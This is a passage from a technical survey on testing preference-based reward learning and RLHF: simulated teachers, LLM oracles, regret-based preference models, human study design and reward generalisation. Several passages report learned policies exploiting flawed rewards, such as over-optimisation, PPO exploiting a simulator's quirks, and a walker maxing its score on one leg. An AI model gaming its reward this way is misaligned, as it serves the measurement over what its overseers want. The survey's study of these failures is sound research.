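1. If both clips' total rewards are below a skip threshold, it discards the query.
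2. If the totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip at random, using the probability below.
4. It reverses that choice with probability ε.

The probability of picking clip σ₁ in the third step is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{1}\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{1}\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t^{2}\big)}$$

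Here r_t¹ and r_t² are the true rewards at step t of the two clips, and β is the teacher's rationality. With γ = 1, every step counts equally and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β added. With γ below 1, later steps count more, as they might for someone who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip with γ = 0.9, the last ten steps get about 65% of the total weight.

The benchmark changes one setting at a time. The last column of the table shows how each teacher would answer if the two clips had totals of 11 and 10.

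| Teacher | Change from the perfect teacher | Probability of picking the better clip |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 1 |
| Random | β = 1 instead of infinite | 0.73 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | 1 or 0, depending on when the rewards came |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | 1, or no answer if the threshold is above 11 |
| Tie-declaring | Tie threshold above 0 | 1, or a tie if the threshold is above 1 |

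Raising β to 10 gives the random teacher a 0.99995 probability of answering this query correctly. Adding a 10% mistake rate lowers that to 0.9 × 0.99995 + 0.1 × 0.00005, or about 0.90. A larger reward gap makes the random teacher more reliable but leaves the teacher with the mistake rate at about 0.90. This cap is lower than the 0.95 in Christiano and colleagues' model because half of the random answers in that model are correct by chance.

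The meaning of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10, so β = 1 can describe a careless teacher in one task and a nearly perfect one in another. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for the skip and tie thresholds by setting them to a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If a policy earns 500 in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 2.5. The tie-declaring teacher would call the clips with totals of 11 and 10 equal.

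Lee and colleagues scored each method by its true return divided by the return from reinforcement learning on the true reward. On the arm tasks they used success rates. They ran each method ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, which reduces the influence of unusually good or bad runs. The ratio for returns does not subtract the score of a random policy, so it can be higher than the normalised return defined earlier. If random behaviour earns 100, the learned policy 550 and the reference 1,000, the B-Pref score is 0.55 and the normalised return is 0.50.

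### What the imperfect teachers revealed

The benchmark compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the policy with PPO. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large gains on the robot arm. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and tie-declaring teachers but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues drew no separate conclusion about the short-sighted teacher.

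On the quadruped task, ties and skipped queries were more useful than perfect answers, possibly because the perfect teacher picks a winner even when two clips have almost equal total rewards. This trains the reward model to separate clips that are equally good in practice.

The random teacher's answers follow the same formula that the learner assumes, so a method can do poorly even when its model of the teacher has the right form. The mistaken teacher violates the formula, but correcting for this by softening the labels, as Christiano and colleagues do to allow for random answers, gave only marginal gains on the walker with 500 queries.

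Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE on the quadruped. Choosing by ensemble disagreement or predictive entropy worked best. Choosing clips to cover as many different situations as possible was slower and no better than choosing at random. With the tie-declaring teacher, the uncertainty-based methods received more ties than the others but still achieved higher returns. Asking more questions early or late in training brought no large gain over spreading them evenly.

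These results don't conflict with QPA's advantage over PEBBLE, because the random baseline in B-Pref draws from the whole history instead of recent runs. However, a favourable result on one quadruped task is limited evidence for uncertainty-based selection in general.

### Oracles for text and images

No simple formula gives the true reward for a summary or a photograph of a tidied room, so researchers use another model as the oracle. They can train a reward model on a large set of human comparisons, treat its scores as the true reward, and use it to label new pairs and score the final policy. They can check this model against human comparisons held out from its training, but these cover only responses similar to those people have already judged. If a policy produces very different responses, the oracle may score them incorrectly, which would make the measured true return wrong too.

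Another option is to prompt a language model to choose between two responses. Asghari and colleagues, for example, obtained their ten-fold saving using labels from a simulator based on Google's Gemini. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested prompted oracles unusually thoroughly in *AlpacaFarm*. They combined 13 simulated annotators with different language models, prompts and examples, and reversed 25% of the choices used for training to imitate inconsistent labelling.

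Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, and another crowd worker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. The simulated annotators were therefore about as good as one person at predicting the majority's choice, though they may have made different mistakes. Training labels cost about $300 per 1,000 from people and $6 per 1,000 from the simulated annotators.

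A single GPT-4 prompt also agreed with people about as often, but its answers varied too little. On average, a person's answer differed from the majority of three people's 35% of the time. The equivalent figure was 10% for GPT-4 and 43% for the noisy simulator. As a result, training on GPT-4's labels showed no over-optimisation, whereas optimising the learned reward too far lowered the win rate with labels from people or the noisy simulator. A researcher using GPT-4's labels would therefore have concluded that it was safe to keep optimising for much longer.

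Dubois and colleagues then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated feedback and judging and once with people doing both. All the models in the table started from the language model LLaMA 7B, and their scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model. PPO, best-of-1,024 and expert iteration all use a learned reward model. Best-of-1,024 generates 1,024 responses and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, while expert iteration fine-tunes the model on responses selected this way.

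| Method | Simulated feedback and judging | Human feedback and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two orders differ only in the positions of the models fine-tuned on 10,000 and 52,000 examples, so their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means identical orders. Dubois and colleagues' headline correlation of 0.98 also includes models they did not train, from an untuned LLaMA to GPT-4, and models that differ so much in quality are easier to rank. The simulator preserved the order better than the size of the differences. PPO beat best-of-1,024 by 1.8 percentage points in simulation and 4.4 with people, with a margin of about 1.7 or 1.8 points on each win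 rate.

High agreement can also come from shared biases. Both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators preferred longer responses. Choosing the best of 16 responses by learned reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. When Dubois and colleagues limited ChatGPT's responses to 1,000 characters, the simulator gave it a win rate of 61%. Without that limit, it scored 89% in AlpacaEval, a related test with a slightly different simulated annotator. The instructions in these experiments were fairly simple and had no follow-up turns, so the agreement may not hold for long conversations or specialist questions.

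### Vision-language models as labellers

In robot tasks, a vision-language model can compare images of two outcomes with a written description of the task. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) combines an expensive oracle with a cheaper model that only measures how well an image matches a text. Its method, ROVED, adds up these scores over each clip and provisionally labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

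The reward model then checks each provisional label. ROVED keeps the label if the reward model gives it a high enough probability, and reverses it if that probability is below 1 in 1,000. Some of the pairs in between go to the oracle, whose answers also improve the model that produces the provisional labels. After 250 initial oracle labels, each round produces 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 uncertain pairs to the oracle.

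On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs each, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle queries. When ROVED started with a model already adapted to a related task, the reduction was 75% to 90%. In a separate test on some of the tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED matched or outperformed an existing method using 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query, about as long as a person takes to compare two short clips.

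These savings depend on what counts as an oracle query, because the cheaper model supplies most of the 30,000 training labels. Ghosh and colleagues define the oracle as either a person or a vision-language model, but they don't specify which answered in the main experiments or report a rate of agreement with people. In five expert runs on each of two tasks, the cheaper model's scores tracked progress better after adaptation. This supports using the model on those tasks, but it doesn't show whether people would choose the same clips.

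### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

B-Pref and most reward-learning methods assume that people compare the reward collected within each clip. Suppose the robot in the unit square heads for the trap in one clip and for the goal in another, but reaches neither. The total reward is 0 in both clips, so an oracle that compares totals declares a tie or guesses, although most people would prefer the second clip.

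Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, meaning here how much a clip's decisions reduce the return that was available at its start. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s. When every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip from s₀ to s_H is

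$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t+V^*(s_H)\Big]$$

The probability of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ is then

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a robot is five steps from its goal, so V*(s₀) = −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal ends in a state with value −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps away ends in a state with value −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a summed-reward oracle gives each a probability of 0.5. The regret model gives the clip towards the goal a probability of 0.98.

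When outcomes involve chance, the regret model judges an action by its expected result rather than its actual one. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, while the safe choice earns 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. An errorless summed-reward oracle ranks the three outcomes as win, safe, lose in both cases, so nobody can tell from its answers which choice is better. Adding 2 to every reward also leaves its answers unchanged, because the two clips it compares have the same length. But a robot that earned −1 per step until it reached the goal would then earn +1 per step and do best by never reaching it. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length.

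To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowd workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards in dollars. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people, after removing participants who misunderstood the game. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answers people gave, so even the regret model was far from predicting individual answers reliably.

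The difference mattered most when labels were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, learning with the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than learning with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected additional preferences specifically to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than a random policy, so the comparison was not biased against it. But the task was small, and participants had learned its rewards before answering.

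*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with. A regret-based learner must estimate the best possible return under each candidate reward, which takes more computation. The choice between summed reward and regret makes no difference if both clips start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the choice matters more for short clips of robot behaviour.

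*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people's preferences reflect regret but the learner assumes they reflect summed reward. In a deterministic task, negative regret equals the sum of the true reward after potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential. The learner could therefore still find the right policy in the training environment. But V* depends on that environment's dynamics, so a model that scores only states and actions could lead to bad policies if the dynamics change, a risk that testing with a summed-reward oracle would not reveal.

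### How a simulated test can mislead

Researchers can give a method an unrealistic advantage by tuning its settings on the true reward. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with budgets from 1,000 to 30,000 labels to find how many it needed for more than 50% success on each task, and used the results to set their oracle budgets. When people provide the labels, each trial of an active learner needs new ones, so trying 20 settings with 1,000 labels each would take 20,000 labels before the reported run. A large drop in performance when the same settings are used on a new task is a sign of this problem. To avoid it, researchers can choose the settings on some tasks and report results only on others.

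Using one simulator for both labelling and judging can reward a method for learning the simulator's quirks. In AlpacaFarm, PPO trained on the simulator's labels had a win rate of 46.8% when the simulator judged it, compared with 36.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. That ten-point gain disappeared with human judges, who gave the same two kinds of model 43% and 44%, respectively. PPO trained on human labels reached 55% with human judges. Noise in the simulated labels may have made the trained policy worse, but it doesn't explain why the policy's win rate still rose when the simulator judged it. A judge that wasn't used for labelling provides a better test, and people should also compare a sample of the final responses. Human judging cost $242 per model in AlpacaFarm.

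Simulated errors also often don't depend on how hard the question is. The mistaken teacher in B-Pref reverses obvious answers as often as close ones, and the training simulator in AlpacaFarm reverses a quarter of its answers regardless of difficulty. People probably make more errors on close pairs, which active learners tend to choose. If a person's error rate on these pairs is 30% instead of 10%, a question that separates two equally likely hypotheses provides about 0.12 bits instead of 0.53. A simulator with a constant 10% error rate could therefore exaggerate the benefit of active learning.

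Repeating a query reduces independent errors. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if a camera angle makes a robot appear to hold an object it has missed, people may make the same mistake every time. Researchers can test how a method handles errors by making the simulated oracle err more often on close pairs and consistently on certain kinds of clips. A method that depends on averaging out mistakes should do worse with consistent errors.

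A simulated reward can also be too easy to learn. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, the true reward was a weighted sum of the same features the learner used, so some set of weights matched it exactly. A person may care about things the learner's inputs leave out. Unusually high accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a sign that the simulated reward is too easy, especially if accuracy falls sharply when people provide the labels. To make the test harder, researchers can hide a relevant feature from the learner or give it camera images instead of exact positions. With language models, they can use an oracle from a different model family than the learner.

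### Whether the ranking survives a new oracle

Changing the oracle can reverse the ranking of methods. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO when the labels and judgements came from the single GPT-4 prompt, but PPO was better when they came from people. A researcher who had used only GPT-4 would have picked the wrong method, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

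A useful check is to rerun every method with several oracles while keeping the method's settings fixed. One oracle can give perfect answers as a reference, while a second makes more errors on close pairs and sometimes reports a tie. A small set of human answers can help set the second oracle's reliability, β. If people choose the better clip 80% of the time when the reward difference is 1, the matching β is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

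For tasks with short clips, researchers should also test with an oracle that compares clips by regret. This oracle needs an estimate of the optimal value function V*, which researchers can often get from the agent they already trained on the true reward as a reference. They should report the gap between methods under each oracle alongside the variation between training runs, because the ranking of two methods with nearly equal scores can change by chance.

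If the ranking stays the same across the simulated oracles, the result does not depend on any one model of how people answer, though all the models may leave out the same human error. If the ranking changes, the differences between the oracles that produced different rankings show what to measure in people, such as how often they make mistakes on close pairs or whether they judge a clip by what they expect to happen next.

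## Testing with human subjects

Researchers cannot directly observe a person's reward function, so in studies with people they use a proxy, usually held-out choices, ratings of the final behaviour or a task with an agreed score.

The best possible accuracy on held-out choices is below 100% because people are inconsistent. Suppose someone picks the option they prefer with probability q on every pair, and gives the same answer to a repeated pair 80% of the time. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, so q is about 0.89, and even a perfect reward model would predict only about 89% of the answers correctly. Better predictions also don't guarantee better behaviour, as the PreferenceEKF experiments showed.

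Ratings measure the behaviour itself, and ideally come from people who don't know which method produced it. But ratings depend on each rater's standards, which can change during a session.

Researchers can tell participants what goal to pursue, as in the CRED user study, and then use an agreed score to measure how closely the result matches that goal. The score is precise but may leave out things people care about. For example, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained a simulated walker on a benchmark's own reward function, and the walker achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, *PEBBLE* trained it to walk on both legs.

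### Early tests with people

Christiano and colleagues compared feedback from people with feedback from an errorless oracle on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and measured performance by each task's true reward.

| Tasks | Human labels | Result with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most simulated robots | 700 | Between half as efficient as the oracle's labels and equally efficient |
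| Ant | 700 | Clearly better than with the oracle's labels |
| Most Atari games | 5,500 | Similar to the oracle's labels or slightly worse; often about as good as 3,300 of them |
| Q\*bert | 5,500 | The policy never got past the first level |
| Enduro | 5,500 | Better than the same reinforcement learning method trained on the game's score |

People spent between 30 minutes and five hours answering queries in each experiment. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle's results are averages over five runs for robot tasks and three for games. Where human feedback looked half as efficient as the oracle's, the cause may therefore be an unlucky run. One of the paper's authors answered the queries for two of the robot tasks, and contractors answered the rest.

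On Ant and Enduro, human feedback provided some information in a more useful form than the true reward did. For Ant, people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In Enduro, a racing game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, so the agent could learn from their feedback before it had passed one.

The instructions required contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened and to consider only events they saw in it. This is close to the oracle's method of adding up the reward within each clip, so the wording also partly explains why human and oracle labels are similar.

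Both teams also taught robots behaviours for which no reward function existed. Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to teach a one-legged hopper to do backflips and 800 to make a HalfCheetah run on one leg, each in under an hour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel taught a hopper to backflip with 50 queries, a cart to swing a pole with 50 and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Their method, PEBBLE, first rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the earliest clips show varied behaviour that people can judge. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience, which lets the agent keep learning from it.

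The two backflip results suggest, but can't establish, an 18-fold reduction in the number of labels needed. In both cases the researchers answered the queries themselves, knew how the algorithm worked and presented the results as videos without a score. The videos show that a few hundred answers or fewer can be enough to teach a new behaviour. Measuring the reduction would require both methods to reach the same standard, with trainers and judges who have no stake in the result.

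### A crowd and an oracle on the same tasks

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, made a much more careful comparison. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, using a version of PEBBLE that also learns how the environment behaves. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps with 1,000 labelled pairs, spread over ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

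In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which the majority could not tell, at most 27 in a round. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random, and repeated this ten times to see how much the selection mattered. The oracle compared total true rewards and never made a mistake.

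The table shows returns as a fraction of those of a policy trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| Stage of training | Stand: people | Stand: oracle | Walk: people | Walk: oracle | Run: people | Run: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
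| Average after step 190,000 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first row is the cleanest comparison because people and the oracle judged the same clips. The reference policy had also received very little training, so the score of 1.01 for running does not mean that the robot ran well. After the first round, each policy produced its own clips, so later differences reflect both the labels and the behaviour being judged.

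Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels did better at first because people declared ties between similar clips, while the oracle always picked a winner in that round. This fits B-Pref's finding that ties were more useful than perfect answers. In the same round of Metcalf and colleagues' study, the majority agreed with the oracle on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in performance, so two sets of labels can disagree often and still train similar policies.

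They explain the reversal at the end by suggesting that people find clips harder to judge as the behaviour approaches the target. However, people agreed with one another more as training went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where P_o is how often two randomly chosen people give the same answer to a pair and P_e is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second and 20% are ties. Chance agreement is then 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. Kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, which with these proportions would mean that agreement rose from 42% to 65%.

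Another explanation is that people increasingly agreed on something the score did not measure. The score was the same reward function that generated the oracle's labels, and it came from the same benchmark suite as the walker that got a full score while walking on one leg. A policy that looks better to people can therefore score worse. Blind ratings of the final policies would help distinguish between the two explanations.

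Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not reliably help. For walking, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs and 0.49 for the 100 with the lowest agreement. The order was the same for standing, but for running the high-agreement pairs did slightly better than random ones. Selecting for agreement may remove the close comparisons from which the reward model learns about small differences.

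The study provides limited evidence about individual users because its labels are majority votes. If each person independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority of 50 people picks it about 90% of the time. Someone training their own robot would provide much noisier labels. The votes also required 100,000 answers per task, with 50 answers for each of 2,000 pairs.

The study also tested only one learning method. It shows that an oracle can approximate a crowd for much of training, but not that two methods would rank in the same order under oracle feedback as under crowd feedback.

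### Sketching rewards in a 3D world

In ReQueST, a method from Reddy and colleagues, people judge imagined behaviour so that an agent can learn about dangers without experiencing them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with people in a 3D environment. The agent had to eat up to three apples without falling off the edge, which gave the study an agreed score for both performance and safety.

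Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the environment, and their runs trained a model that predicts what the agent will see next. For another ten hours, contractors watched clips generated by this model and drew a curve rating each moment from −1 to 1. As instructed, they based the curve on the distance to the nearest visible apple and made it negative near danger.

The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for random actions and three for standard reinforcement learning on the true reward. But the standard agent fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, while ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. All of ReQueST's unsafe events in training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

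Performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 sketches, so exploration took more human time than feedback. Simple labels of good, unsafe or neutral worked poorly, partly because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. The sketches supplied only part of the reward. The researchers had also programmed a bonus of 100 for when a high predicted reward was followed by a sudden drop, which is the pattern that eating an apple produces.

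Rahtz and colleagues report 15 runs for each environment, with five evaluations of each of three reward models. But all three models learned from the same sketches, and one contractor drew all the sketches in each of the two rounds. The repetitions show how much the result varied with the random starting point of training, but not how much it would vary between people.

### Telling a robot what to change

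In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people corrected a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. The person watched one movement and typed a comment such as "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing two movements.

The program represents a movement as a vector φ and a comment as a vector ψ, so that φ + ψ represents the movement after the requested change. It then fits a reward function with the Bradley–Terry model, treating the changed movement as preferred to the original. It also assumes the requested change is better than others the person could have asked for, so one comment provides several comparisons. The program learned these vectors beforehand from 321 movements and 496 sentences, which do not count as queries.

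In one study, ten people each answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with ordinary comparisons. Half started with comments and the rest with comparisons. After every five queries, they rated the movement that the learned reward ranked highest. With comments, ratings were better over the whole session (p < 0.05) and each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. However, eight of the ten people found comparisons convenient, while six found comments convenient.

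Another study with ten people tested whether actively choosing the movement to show was better than choosing at random. Active choice had clearly helped in simulation, but with people its average ratings were only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.33). A significant difference was unlikely because each method showed 20 movements from a pool of only 32, so the two selections shared at least eight if neither method repeated a movement. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap probably reduced the effect, so the study neither confirms nor rules out the advantage seen in simulation.

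### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can deliberately vary the wording of instructions like those Christiano and colleagues used. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested ways to make people's answers fit either the summed-reward model or the regret model without changing what they wanted. Participants first learned the rewards in a grid-based delivery game, then compared pairs of paths. The table shows how well each target model predicted their answers, relative to a control group.

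| Change | People per group | Summed reward as target | Regret as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better (p < 0.01) |
| Train people in one game, then test in another | 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change only the question | 9 | Better (p < 0.05) | Slightly better, not significant |

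Displaying the totals is impractical because it requires knowing the true reward, but the other changes are practical. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

Training people to calculate regret probably failed to carry over to a new game because it tired them. Those participants reported more difficulty focusing than the ones who had learned to add up rewards. The control group's preferences were also closer to the regret model to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

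Answers that fit the assumed model better usually produced better reward functions. However, training people to use summed reward in the original game made the learned reward worse, probably because answers based on summed reward left the reward function ambiguous. In a version of the game with random outcomes, changing the question did not significantly move answers towards either target, but one wording moved them significantly towards a model it was not meant to encourage.

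The significance tests compared individual answers, although the roughly 500 answers in each training group came from ten people. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Even so, when researchers compare learning methods, they can't attribute the whole difference in results to the algorithm if one method's users see a different question or receive more training.

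### Designing a study

A pilot with a few people can reveal problems that a simulated oracle never has. Some of the contractors in Rahtz and colleagues' study felt mildly motion-sick because the interface was slow. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed time just to understand very short clips, and suspected that confusing clips contributed to the failure on Q\*bert. Researchers can use the pilot to choose the clip length, rewrite the instructions and estimate how much people differ. They should leave the pilot participants' answers out of the final analysis, because they changed the study in response to those answers.

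In a within-subject design, each person uses every method, so differences between people largely cancel out. If scores under two methods have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across people, ten people who use both methods give as precise an estimate of the difference as 40 people split into two equal groups. Half should start with each method, because people learn and get tired. A between-subject design, in which each person uses one method, is safer when a method's effects can't be undone, such as when it teaches people to calculate regret.

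Researchers should assign people at random and apply the same exclusion rules to every group. In most of the delivery-game experiments, a new participant replaced each inattentive one and judged the same pairs, which kept the sets of questions identical across groups.

Raters should not know which method produced a policy, and the order or left-right position of the videos should be random. In Hirota and colleagues' studies, people rated the behaviour they had just helped to train, so they inevitably knew whether they had typed comments or compared movements. A separate group could have rated the final movements without knowing this.

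The program should record the time for every answer, including time spent watching the clips. Rahtz and colleagues estimate 90 seconds per sketch, but their total of ten hours for 700 sketches implies about 51 seconds per sketch, a difference that matters for claims about human effort.

"Cannot tell" should be a separate option from a tie. A tie is used to train the reward model to score two clips about equally, while researchers usually discard "cannot tell" answers. Discarded answers add to the number of queries a method needs. If people can't judge 10% of one method's queries and 30% of another's, 100 usable labels take about 111 queries with the first method and 143 with the second.

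Some pairs should be shown to several people, and some to the same person twice. Disagreement between people may reflect different preferences, while a person who contradicts their own earlier answer is more likely to be uncertain or careless. The walker experiments showed that low agreement is not a reason to drop a pair automatically.

Before collecting the main data, researchers should preregister the study by publishing its hypothesis, main measure, exclusion rules, sample size and analysis. Otherwise they can choose the most favourable result afterwards without meaning to. With ten independent measures and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

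### How many comparisons, and from how many people

Suppose people really prefer method A's behaviour to method B's 60% of the time. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent comparisons they need is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx194$$

The 0.5 is the preference rate if the methods are equally good. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of comparisons needed rises quickly for smaller effects, and detecting a 55% preference would take about 783.

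Twelve people who each make 17 comparisons provide 204 answers, but these may not be enough because they are not independent. One person may care mostly about speed and usually prefer option A, while another cares about smoothness and often prefers option B. The first person's 17 answers mostly repeat the same information about that person's taste.

Let m be the number of answers per person and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same person. The effective number of independent comparisons from k people is

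$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If half the population prefers A 45% of the time and the other half prefers it 75% of the time, the average is 60% and ρ is about 0.1. The 204 answers are then equivalent to about 78 independent answers (204/2.6), and the power falls from 80% to roughly 42%.

Asking the same 12 people more questions can't raise the effective sample size above k/ρ = 12/0.1 = 120, because the study still includes only 12 people's tastes. With 200 comparisons each, they provide 2,400 answers but an effective sample of only 115. With 17 comparisons each, the researchers would need about 30 people to reach an effective sample of 194.

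The analysis has to account for this grouping too. A simple approach is to calculate one preference rate per person and test whether the average rate differs from 50%. When each person trains their own reward model, as in Hirota and colleagues' studies, the person is also the natural unit of analysis.

Training runs create the same problem, because 30 people who all judge the same policy from each of two methods are still judging only two policies. The study therefore also needs several independently trained policies per method, with each rater seeing videos from more than one run.

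## Testing whether a learned reward generalises

Most of the experiments so far evaluated a policy in the same environment the labels came from. A reward model can do well there and still give wrong scores to unfamiliar behaviour, which matters if someone later uses it to train a stronger policy or moves the agent to a new environment. The table lists tests from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it requires | Errors it can miss |
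|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Labels only | Wrong scores for behaviour that is rare in the labelled data |
| Distance from the true reward | The true reward and a sample of transitions | Wrong scores for transitions that are rare or absent in the sample |
| Regret after optimisation | The true reward and a full training run | Wrong scores for behaviour that this policy avoids |
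| A fresh policy trained on the frozen reward | Further training runs from scratch | Errors that matter only in other environments |
| A new environment | A second environment and practice in it | Errors that matter only under other changes |

### Small error, large regret

Suppose a robot chooses one of three routes, and the labelled data contain each route with the frequency shown.

| Route | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
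|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model overestimates the reward for the rare route by 2 and makes no other errors, so its average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. A policy that maximises the learned reward always takes the rare route and earns 0. The best policy earns 1, so the regret is 1, the largest possible in this problem.

The mistake would barely affect accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the pairs come from the same data, only about 0.2% of them include the rare route. A test set of 1,000 pairs has a 13.5% chance of containing none. If it does contain some, the mistake would typically lower accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point.

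Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error–regret mismatch. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error does guarantee low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. For a single choice, the reason is easy to derive. Let ε be the average error and q the smallest share of the data that any option has. The policy picks an option that the reward model scores at least as highly as the best one, so the regret cannot exceed the sum of the errors on those two options. Each has a share of at least q, so

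$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

With ε = 0.002 and q = 0.001, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error below 0.0001. A language model can produce so many different responses that q is effectively zero for most of them. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does.

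### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. The numerical difference between them is misleading, because multiplying a reward by 100 or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy. Two rewards can also be nearly equal and still rank policies in opposite orders, as 0.001R and −0.001R do.

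Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

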